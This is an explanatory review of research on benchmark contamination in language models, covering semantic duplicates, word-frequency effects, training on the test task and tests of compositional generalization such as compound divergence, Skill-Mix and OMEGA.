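A language model can complete a passage word for word even when its training corpus contained no exact copy of that passage. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web pages, then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters did so for 151,598 documents. The researchers then removed every exact copy of these 50-token passages from the corpus and trained a new model from scratch, which could still complete about 40% of them.

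The researchers searched the corpus for texts similar to a random sample of these passages and found near-duplicates of every one, which differed just enough to escape the filter. They then repeated the experiment with stricter filters. The strictest removed any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the passages, and the retrained model still completed about 1% of them. The passages it completed were mostly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. Continuing such a list takes more than recalling it, but the corpus probably contained many similar lists. Liu and colleagues found no passage that required a more creative kind of generalization to complete.

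In a second experiment, the researchers chose texts too recent to be in the models' training corpora, including a newspaper article and a company's blog post. They made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each text, for example by replacing tokens at random or switching letters between upper and lower case, and trained existing models on these copies. After training on copies in which half the tokens were random, even a model with half a billion parameters could reproduce one of the texts word for word. The copies contained almost no long runs from the original, but together they contained all the information needed to restore it.

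N-gram overlap is an unreliable guide to what a model learned from its corpus. A text can count as new because it has no long match in the corpus, even though a model could assemble it from several imperfect copies. The absence of a match for a test question rules out little beyond recall of its exact wording.

### Word frequency as a graded measure

Overlap measures count a phrase that occurs once in the corpus the same as one that occurs a million times, but frequency affects a model's predictions. Merrill and colleagues measured the largest Pythia model's loss on the last token of n-grams in human text. For n-grams longer than ten tokens, the loss was about half as high when the n-gram occurred in training as when it didn't. The loss also fell as n-grams became more frequent. Such effects could distort multiple-choice tests, because the label "a)" occurs about twice as often in the Pile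 as "d)".

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested models trained on the Pile. The tasks included arithmetic and unit conversion, and each prompt contained a few worked examples. The models were more accurate when the terms in a question were more common in the corpus. In some cases, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of terms than for the rarest tenth.

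A model that had learned a general procedure for multiplication should do about equally well with common and rare numbers of the same length. A gap this large suggests that these models relied heavily on familiar cases. But the evidence is a correlation, and common numbers may be easier for other reasons, such as tending to be smaller or rounder. These models were also much worse at arithmetic than current ones, so we can infer little about today's models from the size of the gap.

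Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, extended the idea from single terms to whole benchmarks. They compared how often each word occurs in a benchmark and in a training corpus, using the unigram cross-entropy:

UCE = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

Here Q(w) is the word's share of all words in the benchmark, P(w) is its share in the corpus, and the sum runs over each distinct word in the benchmark. The cross-entropy is low when the benchmark's common words are also common in the corpus. Suppose three quarters of a benchmark's words are "the" and one quarter are "enzyme". If "the" makes up 1/16 of a corpus and "enzyme" 1/65,536, the cross-entropy is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 16 = 7 bits. If "enzyme" were 16 times rarer in the corpus, the cross-entropy would be 8 bits.

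The researchers trained models with 400 million to 3.4 billion parameters from scratch on different web corpora, with the same training procedure. They tested the models zero-shot, without worked examples in the prompt. In the largest of these runs, ranking three corpora from lowest to highest cross-entropy gave the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest accuracy on all eight benchmarks shown. C4, the oldest of the three, has the weakest reputation for quality, but it had both the lowest cross-entropy and the highest accuracy on two benchmarks. A general difference in quality between the corpora would not produce this pattern.

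The corpora still differ in genre and in how their creators filtered them. To reduce this problem, Kim and colleagues selected documents within one corpus. They combined seven benchmarks into a target and kept the 20% of documents whose words matched it best. For a 1.34-billion-parameter model trained on FineWeb-Edu, this lowered the cross-entropy from 11.32 to 10.93 bits and raised average accuracy on the seven benchmarks from 59.1 to 61.9%. On four other benchmarks, accuracy rose from 42.6 to 43.4%, which is within the variation between training runs. In a second corpus, DCLM, they varied the proportion of documents they kept, and accuracy on the target rose by about 14 percentage points per bit of reduction in cross-entropy, although the actual reductions were only fractions of a bit.

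Copies of test questions in the corpus could also have produced these gains. Kim and colleagues searched samples of the corpora for runs of 13 words from the benchmarks. For nine of the twelve benchmarks, fewer than 0.3% of the questions had a match in any sample. When they removed matching documents from DCLM and trained again, the gain fell from 4.1 points to 3.4. Verbatim copies therefore explain at most a small part of the gains.

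The scoring method may explain more, because the test program selects the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. A model can therefore score higher by assigning better probabilities to the benchmark's typical words, without solving more problems. Cross-entropy also did not predict how the corpora ranked on tests of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English. All the models in these comparisons had only been pretrained, so the results may not carry over to models with extensive post-training.

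Almost all of the benchmarks' words occurred in every corpus, so practically nothing in the tests was new as measured by single-word overlap (n = 1). Accuracy still varied with how common the words were. The words themselves may not be the cause, because documents that use a benchmark's vocabulary tend to be about the same subjects, so selecting them also gives the model more relevant knowledge. Kim and colleagues propose paraphrasing to test how much depends on the exact words, but leave that experiment to future work.

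## Shared content: the same problem in other words

MBPP, a benchmark of beginners' Python exercises, includes a task to write a function that flattens a nested list, turning [1, [2, [3, 4]]] into [1, 2, 3, 4], for example. Spiesberger and colleagues found such a function in Olmo 3's midtraining data. MBPP's own solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists, takes elements off the end one at a time and reverses the result. The function in the corpus goes through the list from the front and calls itself on each list it finds inside. The two programs share almost no wording, so n-gram overlap would class the exercise as new, but a model that had learned to write either program could solve it.

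An exact duplicate is a training item that contains a test item word for word, apart from formatting. A semantic duplicate is worded differently, but a model that learns to solve it can also solve the test item. Paraphrases count as semantic duplicates, and so do training items that pose a more general problem or a different-looking one that the same algorithm solves. Soft contamination is the presence of semantic duplicates of test items in the training corpus.

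### Rephrased test questions

Research on this kind of contamination goes back to an experiment by Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*. They had a language model reword the questions of well-known benchmarks, rejected any rewording that an n-gram filter caught, and trained models on the rest. In one question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the others for $2 each. In the reworded version, the ducks "produce" the eggs and Janet "consumes" three for her "morning meal", but she still earns $18.

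After this training, a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters improved from 28.7% to 95.3% on the original GSM8K questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, it went from 54.8% to 85.9%. A CodeLlama model of the same size rose from 36.0% to 81.1% on the programming benchmark HumanEval, where GPT-4 scored 67.0%. Even training on Chinese translations of the MMLU questions and answer options raised the Llama model's MMLU score to 80.9%.

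These figures show how much contamination rewording can hide, but not how much reworded test data inflates scores in practice, because the models were trained only on reworded test questions and went through the MMLU set 16 times. To find such data in real training sets, Yang and colleagues used an embedding search to select the training texts closest to each test item, then asked a strong language model whether any of them was a rewording. They found overlap with 8 to 18% of HumanEval in two public pretraining datasets.

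### Searching Olmo 3's training corpus

Spiesberger and colleagues searched a larger corpus and used the broader definition. They compared each test item with about 350 million texts from Olmo 3's corpus, covering one per cent of the pretraining data and all of the post-training data. Besides MBPP, they looked for duplicates of items from CodeForces (contest programming problems), ZebraLogic (logic grid puzzles) and MuSR (of which they used 250 murder mysteries).

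For the two programming benchmarks, the researchers kept the 0.1% of texts with the highest cosine similarity to each test item, then took up to 100 of these per item from each of five training datasets. Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged how each text was related to the test item. For the pairs that Flash accepted, the larger Gemini 3 Pro then checked whether the training text supplied the algorithm that the test problem needs.

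All MBPP problems had at least one semantic duplicate, and for 90% of them the closest text was a duplicate. Of the CodeForces problems, 75.9% had at least one duplicate, but the closest text was a duplicate for only 28.4%. Easier contest problems were more likely to have one. MuSR had no semantic duplicates, and no text had a cosine similarity above about 0.4 to any of its mysteries. ZebraLogic had few semantic duplicates, but Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's test puzzles, an error that the Olmo team has since fixed.

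To measure the first judge's errors, the researchers labelled 190 pairs themselves. The judge recognized at least 96% of the pairs that stated the same problem. It missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. Because the judge missed more duplicates than it wrongly accepted, and the search covered little of the pretraining data, the researchers call their prevalence figures lower bounds.

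That is less certain for CodeForces than it sounds. A problem counts as duplicated if even one candidate is accepted as a match, so the chance of a false match grows with the number of candidates. If a judge wrongly accepted one pair in a hundred, a problem with no real duplicates would have a 63% chance of at least one false match among 100 candidates. This hardly matters for MBPP, where about 40% of the sampled candidates were duplicates, but a typical CodeForces problem had only a few duplicates. The first judge made no mistakes on unrelated CodeForces pairs, but it was checked on only 23. The second judge should have removed some false matches, though the published error rates don't cover it.

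A further classification, again by a language model, sorted 2,350 of the accepted pairs by the form of duplication.

| Relation of the training item to the test item | CodeForces (%) | MBPP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3 | 2.2 |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9 | 19.3 |
| Same problem in another programming language | 0.3 | 7.9 |
| Same problem in another natural language | 1.6 | 1.0 |
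| Complementary problem | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| More general problem | 8.0 | 22.6 |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2 | 42.9 |

Only 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs state the same problem in other words, including translations. Most of the other pairs share a method. These are percentages of pairs, so we can't use them to work out how many test problems would still have a duplicate under a narrower definition.

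A duplicated problem doesn't always come with a usable solution. In one CodeForces problem, Alice and Bob take turns eating cakes, and the task is to calculate how many Alice gets if both play optimally. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data contains the same problem, but its answer is a program that prints 0 when there is only one cake, even though Alice would eat it. The program given for another duplicated problem tries every substring of strings up to 200,000 letters long, which would take far too long in a contest. A model trained on these examples has seen the problems but has not learned to solve them from the answers supplied.

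### What standard filters remove

Spiesberger and colleagues ran published decontamination methods on the duplicate pairs they had found. GPT-4's method, which searches for shared runs of 50 characters, removed the most, but only 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. All the methods together removed 10.9% and 0.6%, respectively.

The Olmo team had already filtered the corpus before this test, so the duplicates that are easiest to catch may have been gone. Filters based on wording also can't be expected to detect pairs of different problems that share an algorithm, and such pairs make up much of the collection. But the filters clearly miss paraphrases too, which make up 19% of the sampled MBPP pairs, far more than the filters removed.

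Most developers rely on such filters. In the nine model reports that the researchers reviewed, every method described in any detail compares wording. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) describes a synthetic corpus of 159.6 million documents on science and technology, whose developers also checked for contamination using n-gram overlap. They found 17 contaminated documents and concluded that all their reported scores were trustworthy. That conclusion goes too far, because a model that generates exercises can easily reproduce the content of a test question in different words.

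Practice is starting to change for smaller datasets. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) reports comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items by exact matching, near-duplicate retrieval and an assessment of meaning. Doing the same for trillions of tokens would be expensive. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest using small classifiers for this, and the two they trained agreed with the language-model judge on 95 to 97% of new pairs.

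### Training on duplicates

To test whether duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original items from both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote worked solutions for the training items. Each benchmark also had a control, a different benchmark from roughly the same field. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Similar text" means the non-duplicate texts in the corpus with the highest cosine similarity to the test items.

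| Benchmark and control | Fine-tuned on | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, TrueDetective | Nothing | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Semantic duplicates (new story, same logic) | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| | Similar text | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| ZebraLogic, ARC-Challenge | Nothing | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
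| | Semantic duplicates (paraphrased) | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| | Semantic duplicates (all changes combined) | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| | Similar text | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP, HumanEval | Nothing | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| | Similar text | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

The effect was largest for MuSR. Each of its murder mysteries comes from a hidden tree of facts about the suspects' means, motive and opportunity. The researchers made semantic duplicates by generating a new story from the same tree. For some versions, they first changed facts that don't affect the solution. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points with each version.

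Accuracy rose equally on both halves, so the model gained nothing extra from having seen a mystery's own duplicate. It seems to have learned how to solve this type of mystery in general. Training on new mysteries from the same generator, unrelated to any test item, might have worked just as well, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. The worked solutions also contributed. Accuracy after training was about 82% when the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote them and about 86% when Opus 4.5 did.

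On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates barely helped. One version, which combined paraphrasing with a new order of clues and new categories, such as shapes instead of colours, lowered accuracy by more than 8 points on both halves. The researchers suspect that the combined changes made the training puzzles and their solutions too different from the test puzzles. The results for this benchmark are hard to interpret because the model had already trained on about half of the test puzzles.

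On MBPP, exact duplicates mostly helped with the exercises they copied, while semantic duplicates helped about equally with seen and unseen exercises. The 7-point gain on unseen exercises is uncertain because each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points.

The researchers conclude from the comparison with similar text that sharing a topic isn't enough to raise scores. But the corpus contained nothing very similar to MuSR, so the comparison tests little for that benchmark. The paper also mentions solutions by Opus 4.5 only for the duplicates, so better solutions could account for part of the difference.

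These experiments used far more duplicates than a model would normally encounter. To design a more realistic test, Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are semantic duplicates of any given MBPP item. They took 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and replaced 500 with duplicates of MuSR mysteries, four for each of the 125 in the seen half. They trained three base models on this mixture and on the original set. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the unseen mysteries was as follows.

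| Model | Before fine-tuning | Original set | With semantic duplicates | With exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 49.8 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Semantic duplicates therefore added 10 to 11 points on mysteries that had no duplicate in the training data. *Soft contamination*, a summary of an earlier version of the study, reported this gain as 13 to 19 points.

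The result for Olmo 3 is the least secure. After five passes, the duplicates had made no difference on the unseen half, and part of the later gap came from a fall in the score of the model trained on the original set, from 57.4% to 51.0%. The rate of duplication is also realistic only for a single item. Because the researchers duplicated all 125 mysteries at once, 5% of the training examples were murder mysteries in the style of the test. They took the rate from MBPP, whose simple exercises are widely duplicated, and applied it to a benchmark that has no duplicates in the corpus.

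### Shallow generalization and its controls

Spiesberger and colleagues call generalization shallow if the gains from training on duplicates extend to unseen items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. For example, a model that became better at reasoning about evidence by training on duplicates of MuSR's mysteries should also improve on other detective stories. If it improves only on MuSR, it may have learned something specific to how MuSR's mysteries are constructed, and its score would then rise by more than its ability to reason about evidence.

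The evidence that the gains stay within a benchmark is weaker than the evidence for the gains themselves. TrueDetective, the control for MuSR, is so hard for Olmo 3 that the model scores 28%, close to the 24% it would get by guessing. Olmo 3 could therefore have improved at detective puzzles without the test showing it. The Qwen3 model trained on duplicates did improve modestly on TrueDetective. ARC-Challenge, the control for ZebraLogic, consists of science questions, and semantic duplicates did not improve ZebraLogic scores, so there was little gain to transfer.

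HumanEval was the best match of the three controls because it tests the same skill as MBPP, and the gains did transfer to it. Fine-tuning on semantic duplicates of MBPP exercises raised the HumanEval score by almost 12 points, more than it raised the MBPP score. However, HumanEval may not have been new to Olmo 3. According to *Dolma* (2024), a corpus for earlier Olmo models contained more than 90% of the HumanEval test set. Earlier exposure wouldn't by itself explain the higher score, because the same model had scored 55.3% before the fine-tuning. The duplicates may have contributed to the rise by including several different programs for each exercise, with a comment explaining every line.

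The researchers acknowledge most of these weaknesses and recommend controls that come from the same domain and on which the model scores well above chance. Another weakness is that the study found widespread semantic duplicates for CodeForces and MBPP, but its strongest evidence that they inflate scores comes from MuSR, which had none. MBPP is the only benchmark with both natural semantic duplicates and a clear gain from training on them, and that gain was not shallow.

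Searches up to October 2026 found no independent replication or detailed critique of the study. *SPENCE* (2026) describes a related test that rewords the test questions instead of the training items. It uses four benchmarks in which a model turns a question into a database query. On the three older benchmarks, accuracy depended on how far a question's sentence structure departed from the original, but on the newer BIRD it did not. One would expect this pattern if the models had trained on the older questions. However, the method can detect only an advantage tied to the original wording, and the advantage from semantic duplicates may not depend on that wording.

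### Training on the test task

A model can also gain an advantage from practising the type of task in a benchmark, even if its training data contain no duplicates of the items. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) use "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about the tests during training, such as adding question-and-answer data to pretraining or choosing pretraining data by their effect on benchmark scores. They consider this acceptable or at least unavoidable, not misconduct.

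They compared 56 pretrained models on MMLU and GSM8K, fitting the formula

accuracy = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · N

Here r is the accuracy from guessing, C is the amount of computation used in pretraining, and c is the point at which models start to do better than chance. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is how much better newer models do with the same amount of computation. It was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

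Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same practice questions before testing it. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the gap between them almost disappeared. This suggests that the newer models had scored higher mainly because they had already been trained on such tasks.

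A second experiment separates practice with a format from knowledge of the questions. HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge normally score a model by which answer text it assigns the highest probability, and newer models had no advantage over older ones under this scoring. When the researchers presented the same questions with lettered options, as in MMLU, the newer models did much better. If the newer models had memorized the questions and answers, they should have had an advantage in the original format too.

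This plausibly explains the results on MuSR, where the equal gains on the two halves seem to come more from practice than from recall. The researchers' remedy is to give all models the same practice before comparing them. This makes comparisons fairer, but it requires a lot of fine-tuning, and for some tasks suitable data are expensive or unavailable. It also doesn't show how well a model could have done on an unfamiliar task without that practice.

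### Where "the same problem" ends

One MBPP exercise is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any substring of a binary string. Spiesberger and colleagues list it as a duplicate of a training item that involves finding the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list. Replacing every 0 with +1 and every 1 with −1 turns the exercise into the training item, but someone who knew only the training item would still have to think of this conversion. Whether learning the training item "suffices" for the exercise depends on how much of the exercise's difficulty lies in the conversion.

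A good argument for the broad definition is that if a benchmark is meant to show that a model can find a method for itself, a document that teaches the method spoils the test just as a copied question does. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) likewise argues that paraphrases, fragments of solutions and synthetic data can still point a model to the answer after developers remove exact copies. A definition limited to paraphrases would count a problem as new even if its author had only changed the cakes in an old problem to coins.

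On the other hand, if a training item that teaches the general method counts as a duplicate, having learned the method counts as contamination. A student who learns long division from a textbook and then divides two numbers in an exam hasn't cheated, although the textbook contains everything needed to answer the question. MBPP consists of tasks that beginners should be able to solve, so almost any corpus from which a model could learn Python will contain the methods for all of them. The finding that 100% of its problems have duplicates is therefore unsurprising, and it doesn't show that models recall the answers. The broad definition can count every successful use of earlier learning as evidence against the model, as can Kambhampati's argument that training on planning problems converts planning into retrieval.

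It also assumes that a model can recognize a familiar method behind different wording and adapt it, which is doubtful if the retrieval view is right. Recognizing and adapting the method may be most of the difficulty with the most common kind of CodeForces duplicate, which shares only an algorithm with the test problem. The fine-tuning experiments don't settle how much such duplicates help, because their semantic duplicates were mostly close variants of the test items.

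Spiesberger and colleagues consider the objection that none of this matters in practice if developers can bring all common tasks into the training distribution. They reply that developers should then say openly that they have stopped separating training and test data, and that even perfect interpolation may not amount to generalization outside the distribution. They describe benchmark gains as partly shallow but say explicitly that the gains are not illusory.

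Whether an overlap counts as contamination depends on what the score is meant to show. A paraphrase of a test question in the corpus undermines the claim that the model worked out the answer without having seen the question. An item that shares only the method doesn't affect that claim, but it does undermine the claim that the model invented the method. Reporting these kinds of overlap separately would be more informative than giving a single prevalence figure.

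Benchmark designers can also decide what a model is allowed to learn before the test. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, gives a system five training tasks and then five test tasks in the same simulated company. Its designers warn that improvement may come from reusing a template if the training tasks demonstrate the whole test procedure, and that a lack of improvement proves nothing if the training tasks are unrelated to the test. They therefore spread individual rules across the training tasks, combine them differently in the test tasks, and record which parts of each test a system could have learned beforehand.

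## New combinations of familiar parts

Suppose someone asks a language model for a contract between a beekeeper and an almond grower, written in limericks. A large web corpus probably contains contracts for renting out beehives, limericks about bees and limericks about contract law. Every word in the request is common, but probably no document combines bees, contracts and limericks. The request has compositional novelty, which means it is a new combination of parts that each occurred in training.

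A new combination of familiar parts differs from new wording. If someone paraphrased an existing beehive contract, most of the paraphrase's longer n-grams would be new, but the combination of ideas would not. A new combination also differs from new content, such as a problem whose method no document demonstrates, because all of its parts are already in the corpus. An unsolved problem in mathematics may be new only as a combination, if known methods turn out to be enough to solve it.

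A model can't answer a request for a new combination of familiar parts by recalling one document and adjusting it a little. But it could still retrieve the parts separately and join them, so the strength of the evidence depends on how hard they are to join. It also depends on what counts as a part, because every English text combines familiar letters but hardly any combines familiar paragraphs.

### Compound divergence

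In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) defined the parts explicitly by generating their test questions from rules. They call the rules "atoms" and the ways the rules combine "compounds". They think a good test keeps the frequencies of the atoms nearly the same in training and test data while making the frequencies of the compounds as different as possible. If a model fails such a test, the rarity of the parts can't be the reason.

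To compare the two sets of frequencies, they use the Chernoff coefficient:

C_α(P, Q) = Σ pₖ^α · qₖ^(1−α)

Here pₖ is the share of item k in the training data, qₖ is its share in the test data, and the sum runs over all items. The coefficient is 1 when the shares are identical and 0 when the two sets have no item in common. The divergence is one minus the coefficient:

atom divergence = 1 − C_0.5, calculated for the atoms

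compound divergence = 1 − C_0.1, calculated for the compounds

Setting α = 0.5 gives training and test shares equal weight. With α = 0.1, the exponent on the training share is so small that whether a compound occurs in training matters much more than how often it does.

The following toy example has two question patterns ("Who …" and "Did Nolan …") and two verbs.

| Question | Training set A | Training set B | Test set |
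|---|---|---|---|
| Who directed this film? | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| Who produced this film? | 5% | 0% | 45% |
| Did Nolan direct this film? | 5% | 0% | 45% |
| Did Nolan produce this film? | 45% | 50% | 5% |

Each pattern and each verb appears in half of the questions in all three sets, so the atom divergence is 0 for both training sets. For set A, the first and last questions each contribute 0.45^0.1 × 0.05^0.9 = 0.062 to the coefficient, and the middle two each contribute 0.05^0.1 × 0.45^0.9 = 0.361. The total is 0.85, so the compound divergence is 0.15. For set B, the middle two contribute nothing and the others contribute 0.063 each, so the compound divergence is 0.87. Nearly all of the increase comes from removing the middle two combinations, which were already rare in set A.

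The full measure also counts larger combinations of rules and gives less weight to a compound that nearly always occurs inside the same larger one. Keysers and colleagues applied the measure to 239,357 questions, mostly about films, which a model had to translate into database queries. They trained three types of neural network from scratch on about 96,000 examples. All three answered more than 97% of the test questions correctly after a random split, but only 15 to 19% after a split with a compound divergence of about 0.7. On SCAN, a set of navigation commands such as "turn left twice and jump", accuracy fell from almost 100% to between 1 and 6%.

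*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) notes that many Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, have since reached high accuracy on datasets of this kind.

In later work, *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) also question whether compound divergence explains the failures. They studied COGS, a dataset in which a model translates English sentences into logical formulas. In training, the word "hedgehog" occurs only as a subject, and the test uses it as an object. Noun phrases like "the cake on the plate" occur only as objects in training and are used as subjects in the test. Earlier studies had found that Transformers handle known words in new positions much better than known structures in new positions, and some researchers took this as a weakness of the architecture.

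Moisio and colleagues blame the dataset, which has many kinds of words but few kinds of phrases. They generated variants of COGS and SCAN that differed in diversity and found that diversity correlated with success equally for words and structures. They point out that this contradicts the negative correlation between compound divergence and accuracy. A low score on new combinations may therefore show only that the training examples were too uniform.

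Researchers also disagree about which combinations a model can fairly be expected to handle. In *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts argue that the gap between an easy and a hard COGS task reflects deep properties of the tasks. Moisio and colleagues trace the idea of a fair task to Geiger and colleagues, who called a training set fair if it gives a simple baseline learner every intermediate step it needs. That learner is a lookup table that stores each step and applies them one after another. Moisio and colleagues consider the requirement too strict. It also complicates the dispute about retrieval, because a system that stores small steps and chains them could pass every test that is fair in this sense.

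### Combinations that pretraining has already supplied

Keysers and colleagues knew everything their networks had been trained on. A pretrained language model has also been trained on a web corpus, where "hedgehog" is often the object of a sentence, so the supposedly new combination may already have appeared in its training data.

In *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022) measured how much this matters by fine-tuning T5, a model pretrained on a trillion tokens, on COGS. With the original words, its accuracy on new combinations was 83%. When they replaced "hedgehog" and the other controlled words with invented strings such as "bahufowu", after checking that these did not occur in the pretraining corpus, accuracy fell to between 64 and 69%. When they instead added new tokens to the vocabulary,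 each with a fresh embedding, accuracy was at most 32%.

The strangeness of the new words could cause part of such a fall, so the researchers also tested the words in new sentences but in the same position as in training. The table compares this test with the test of new positions and omits the new phrase structures.

| Controlled words | Same position as in training (% correct) | New position (% correct) |
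|---|---|---|
| English words | 97 | 96 |
| Invented strings | 70–78 | 74–80 |
| New tokens, random embeddings | 79 | 37 |
| New tokens, embeddings near the average | 38 | 7 |

The model did no worse with invented strings in new positions than in old ones, so its lower score seems to come from trouble with unfamiliar strings rather than with combining. The results for new tokens are better evidence that pretraining had hidden a weakness, because the model could use these tokens in one position but mostly failed in another.

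Even this result may have more to do with adding tokens to a network that is already trained than with combining familiar parts in general. A smaller T5 with no pretraining got 87% right in new positions, compared with 33% for the pretrained version. Evidently, the network could learn the combinations from COGS alone when all its embeddings started out untrained.

The basic warning has held up, however. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) reports that pretrained models did much worse after the researchers replaced the words in such tests, while models without pretraining did not. The same doubt now applies to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Peng, Uselis and colleagues ask in *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest* whether rising scores reflect success on new pairings, such as a familiar colour on a familiar object, or on pairings from the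 training data. In their synthetic dataset, where they knew which pairings were new, accuracy fell as the share of unseen pairings rose.

*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* reports a more direct test, using only images with combinations of objects that were absent from the pretraining corpus. CLIP's performance on these images was still predictable from frequencies in that corpus. The combinations all had a frequency of zero, so the prediction must have relied on the frequencies of smaller parts, such as individual objects. A new combination of common parts is therefore an easier test than a new combination of rare ones.

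### Skill-Mix and the counting argument

For most language models, nobody can check whether the training corpus contains a particular combination. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) relies on probability instead. Its test gives a model a random topic, such as sewing or dueling, and k random skills, such as metaphor or red herring (an irrelevant point that distracts from a question). The model has to show all k skills in at most k − 1 sentences about the topic. Every skill has an entry or listing in Wikipedia, so the parts are familiar.

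There are about 75 million ways to choose five skills from 100, and pairing each set with one of 100 topics gives about 7.5 billion combinations. This count suggests, but doesn't establish, that a model can't have seen most of them. Yu and colleagues estimate that RedPajama, a public training corpus, has up to 50 billion sentences, enough to contain every combination several times.

The argument therefore also needs the skills and topics to be rare. After leaving out 17 common skills, the researchers estimate that an average skill occurs in at most 1.44% of the sentences and an average topic in at most 0.22%. If they occur independently of one another, the expected number of times that the corpus combines a given topic with k given skills is at most

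0.0144^k × 0.0022 × 5 × 10¹⁰

This formula doesn't use the total number of combinations. The table lists the formula's values next to the percentage of combinations for which a model earned full marks. The strict version excludes the common skills and gives no credit for a skill that the text mentions by name.

| Skills (k) | Expected occurrences per combination, at most | GPT-4, ordinary version (%) | GPT-4, strict version (%) | GPT-3.5, strict version (%) |
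|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23,000 | 94 | 95 | 40 |
| 3 | 330 | 68 | 66 | 4 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 52 | 48 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 36 | 12 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.001 | 29 | 8 | – |

With five skills, at most 7% of the combinations can be expected to occur in the corpus, while GPT-4 succeeded with 12%. Even if its successes included every combination in the corpus, about 40% of the successes would be new. Yu and colleagues claim that at least a third are new. With six skills, nearly all the successes would be new. With four or fewer, the argument can't show that any of the successes are new, because the corpus could contain an average combination several times.

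GPT-4's corpus is secret and may be larger than RedPajama. If it had ten times as many sentences, the argument would fail for five skills but still hold for six. The researchers checked independence only for pairs of skills. If several rare skills tend to occur together, for example in satire or textbooks on rhetoric, the expected numbers are too low. The scoring was also generous, since a combination counted as solved if one of three attempts got full marks, and GPT-4 graded its own work. In a small trial, though, human graders disagreed among themselves about as much as GPT-4 disagreed with their average.

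The argument shows at most that the combination was new, not that combining the parts was difficult. Graders award a separate point for each skill, so a text can score well even if its skills don't depend on each other. One example about sewing starts with a metaphor that compares stitches to musical notes, then turns to birdsong after a semicolon. This change of subject earns the point for a red herring, though each half would work without the other. The sentence limit forces at least two skills to share a sentence, and the grader also checks that the text makes sense, but a text can meet both requirements while using each skill independently.

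### Mathematical skills that depend on each other

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to exclude this kind of success from a test of mathematical problems by requiring "true synthesis" of two skills, not just using one after the other. They used reinforcement learning to train a model on problems that need one skill or the other, then tested it on problems that need both.

In one case, the training problems ask for the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers or for the real roots of a polynomial. The test asks for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, such as x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. The first equals (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and the second (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1. Comparing the real roots of the two polynomials would not lead to this answer, because the first has the root 1, the second has 2 and −2, and x² + 1 has no real roots.

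The training greatly improved the individual skills. On one type of geometry problem, accuracy rose nearly 70 percentage points from 13%. But accuracy on the combined problems rose only about 6 points in most cases, and not at all for the polynomial divisors. The two best pairs gained 7.5 and 15 points. When Sun and colleagues replaced one skill in these pairs with a related one, the gain shrank, so training on the individual skills can help when they fit together closely.

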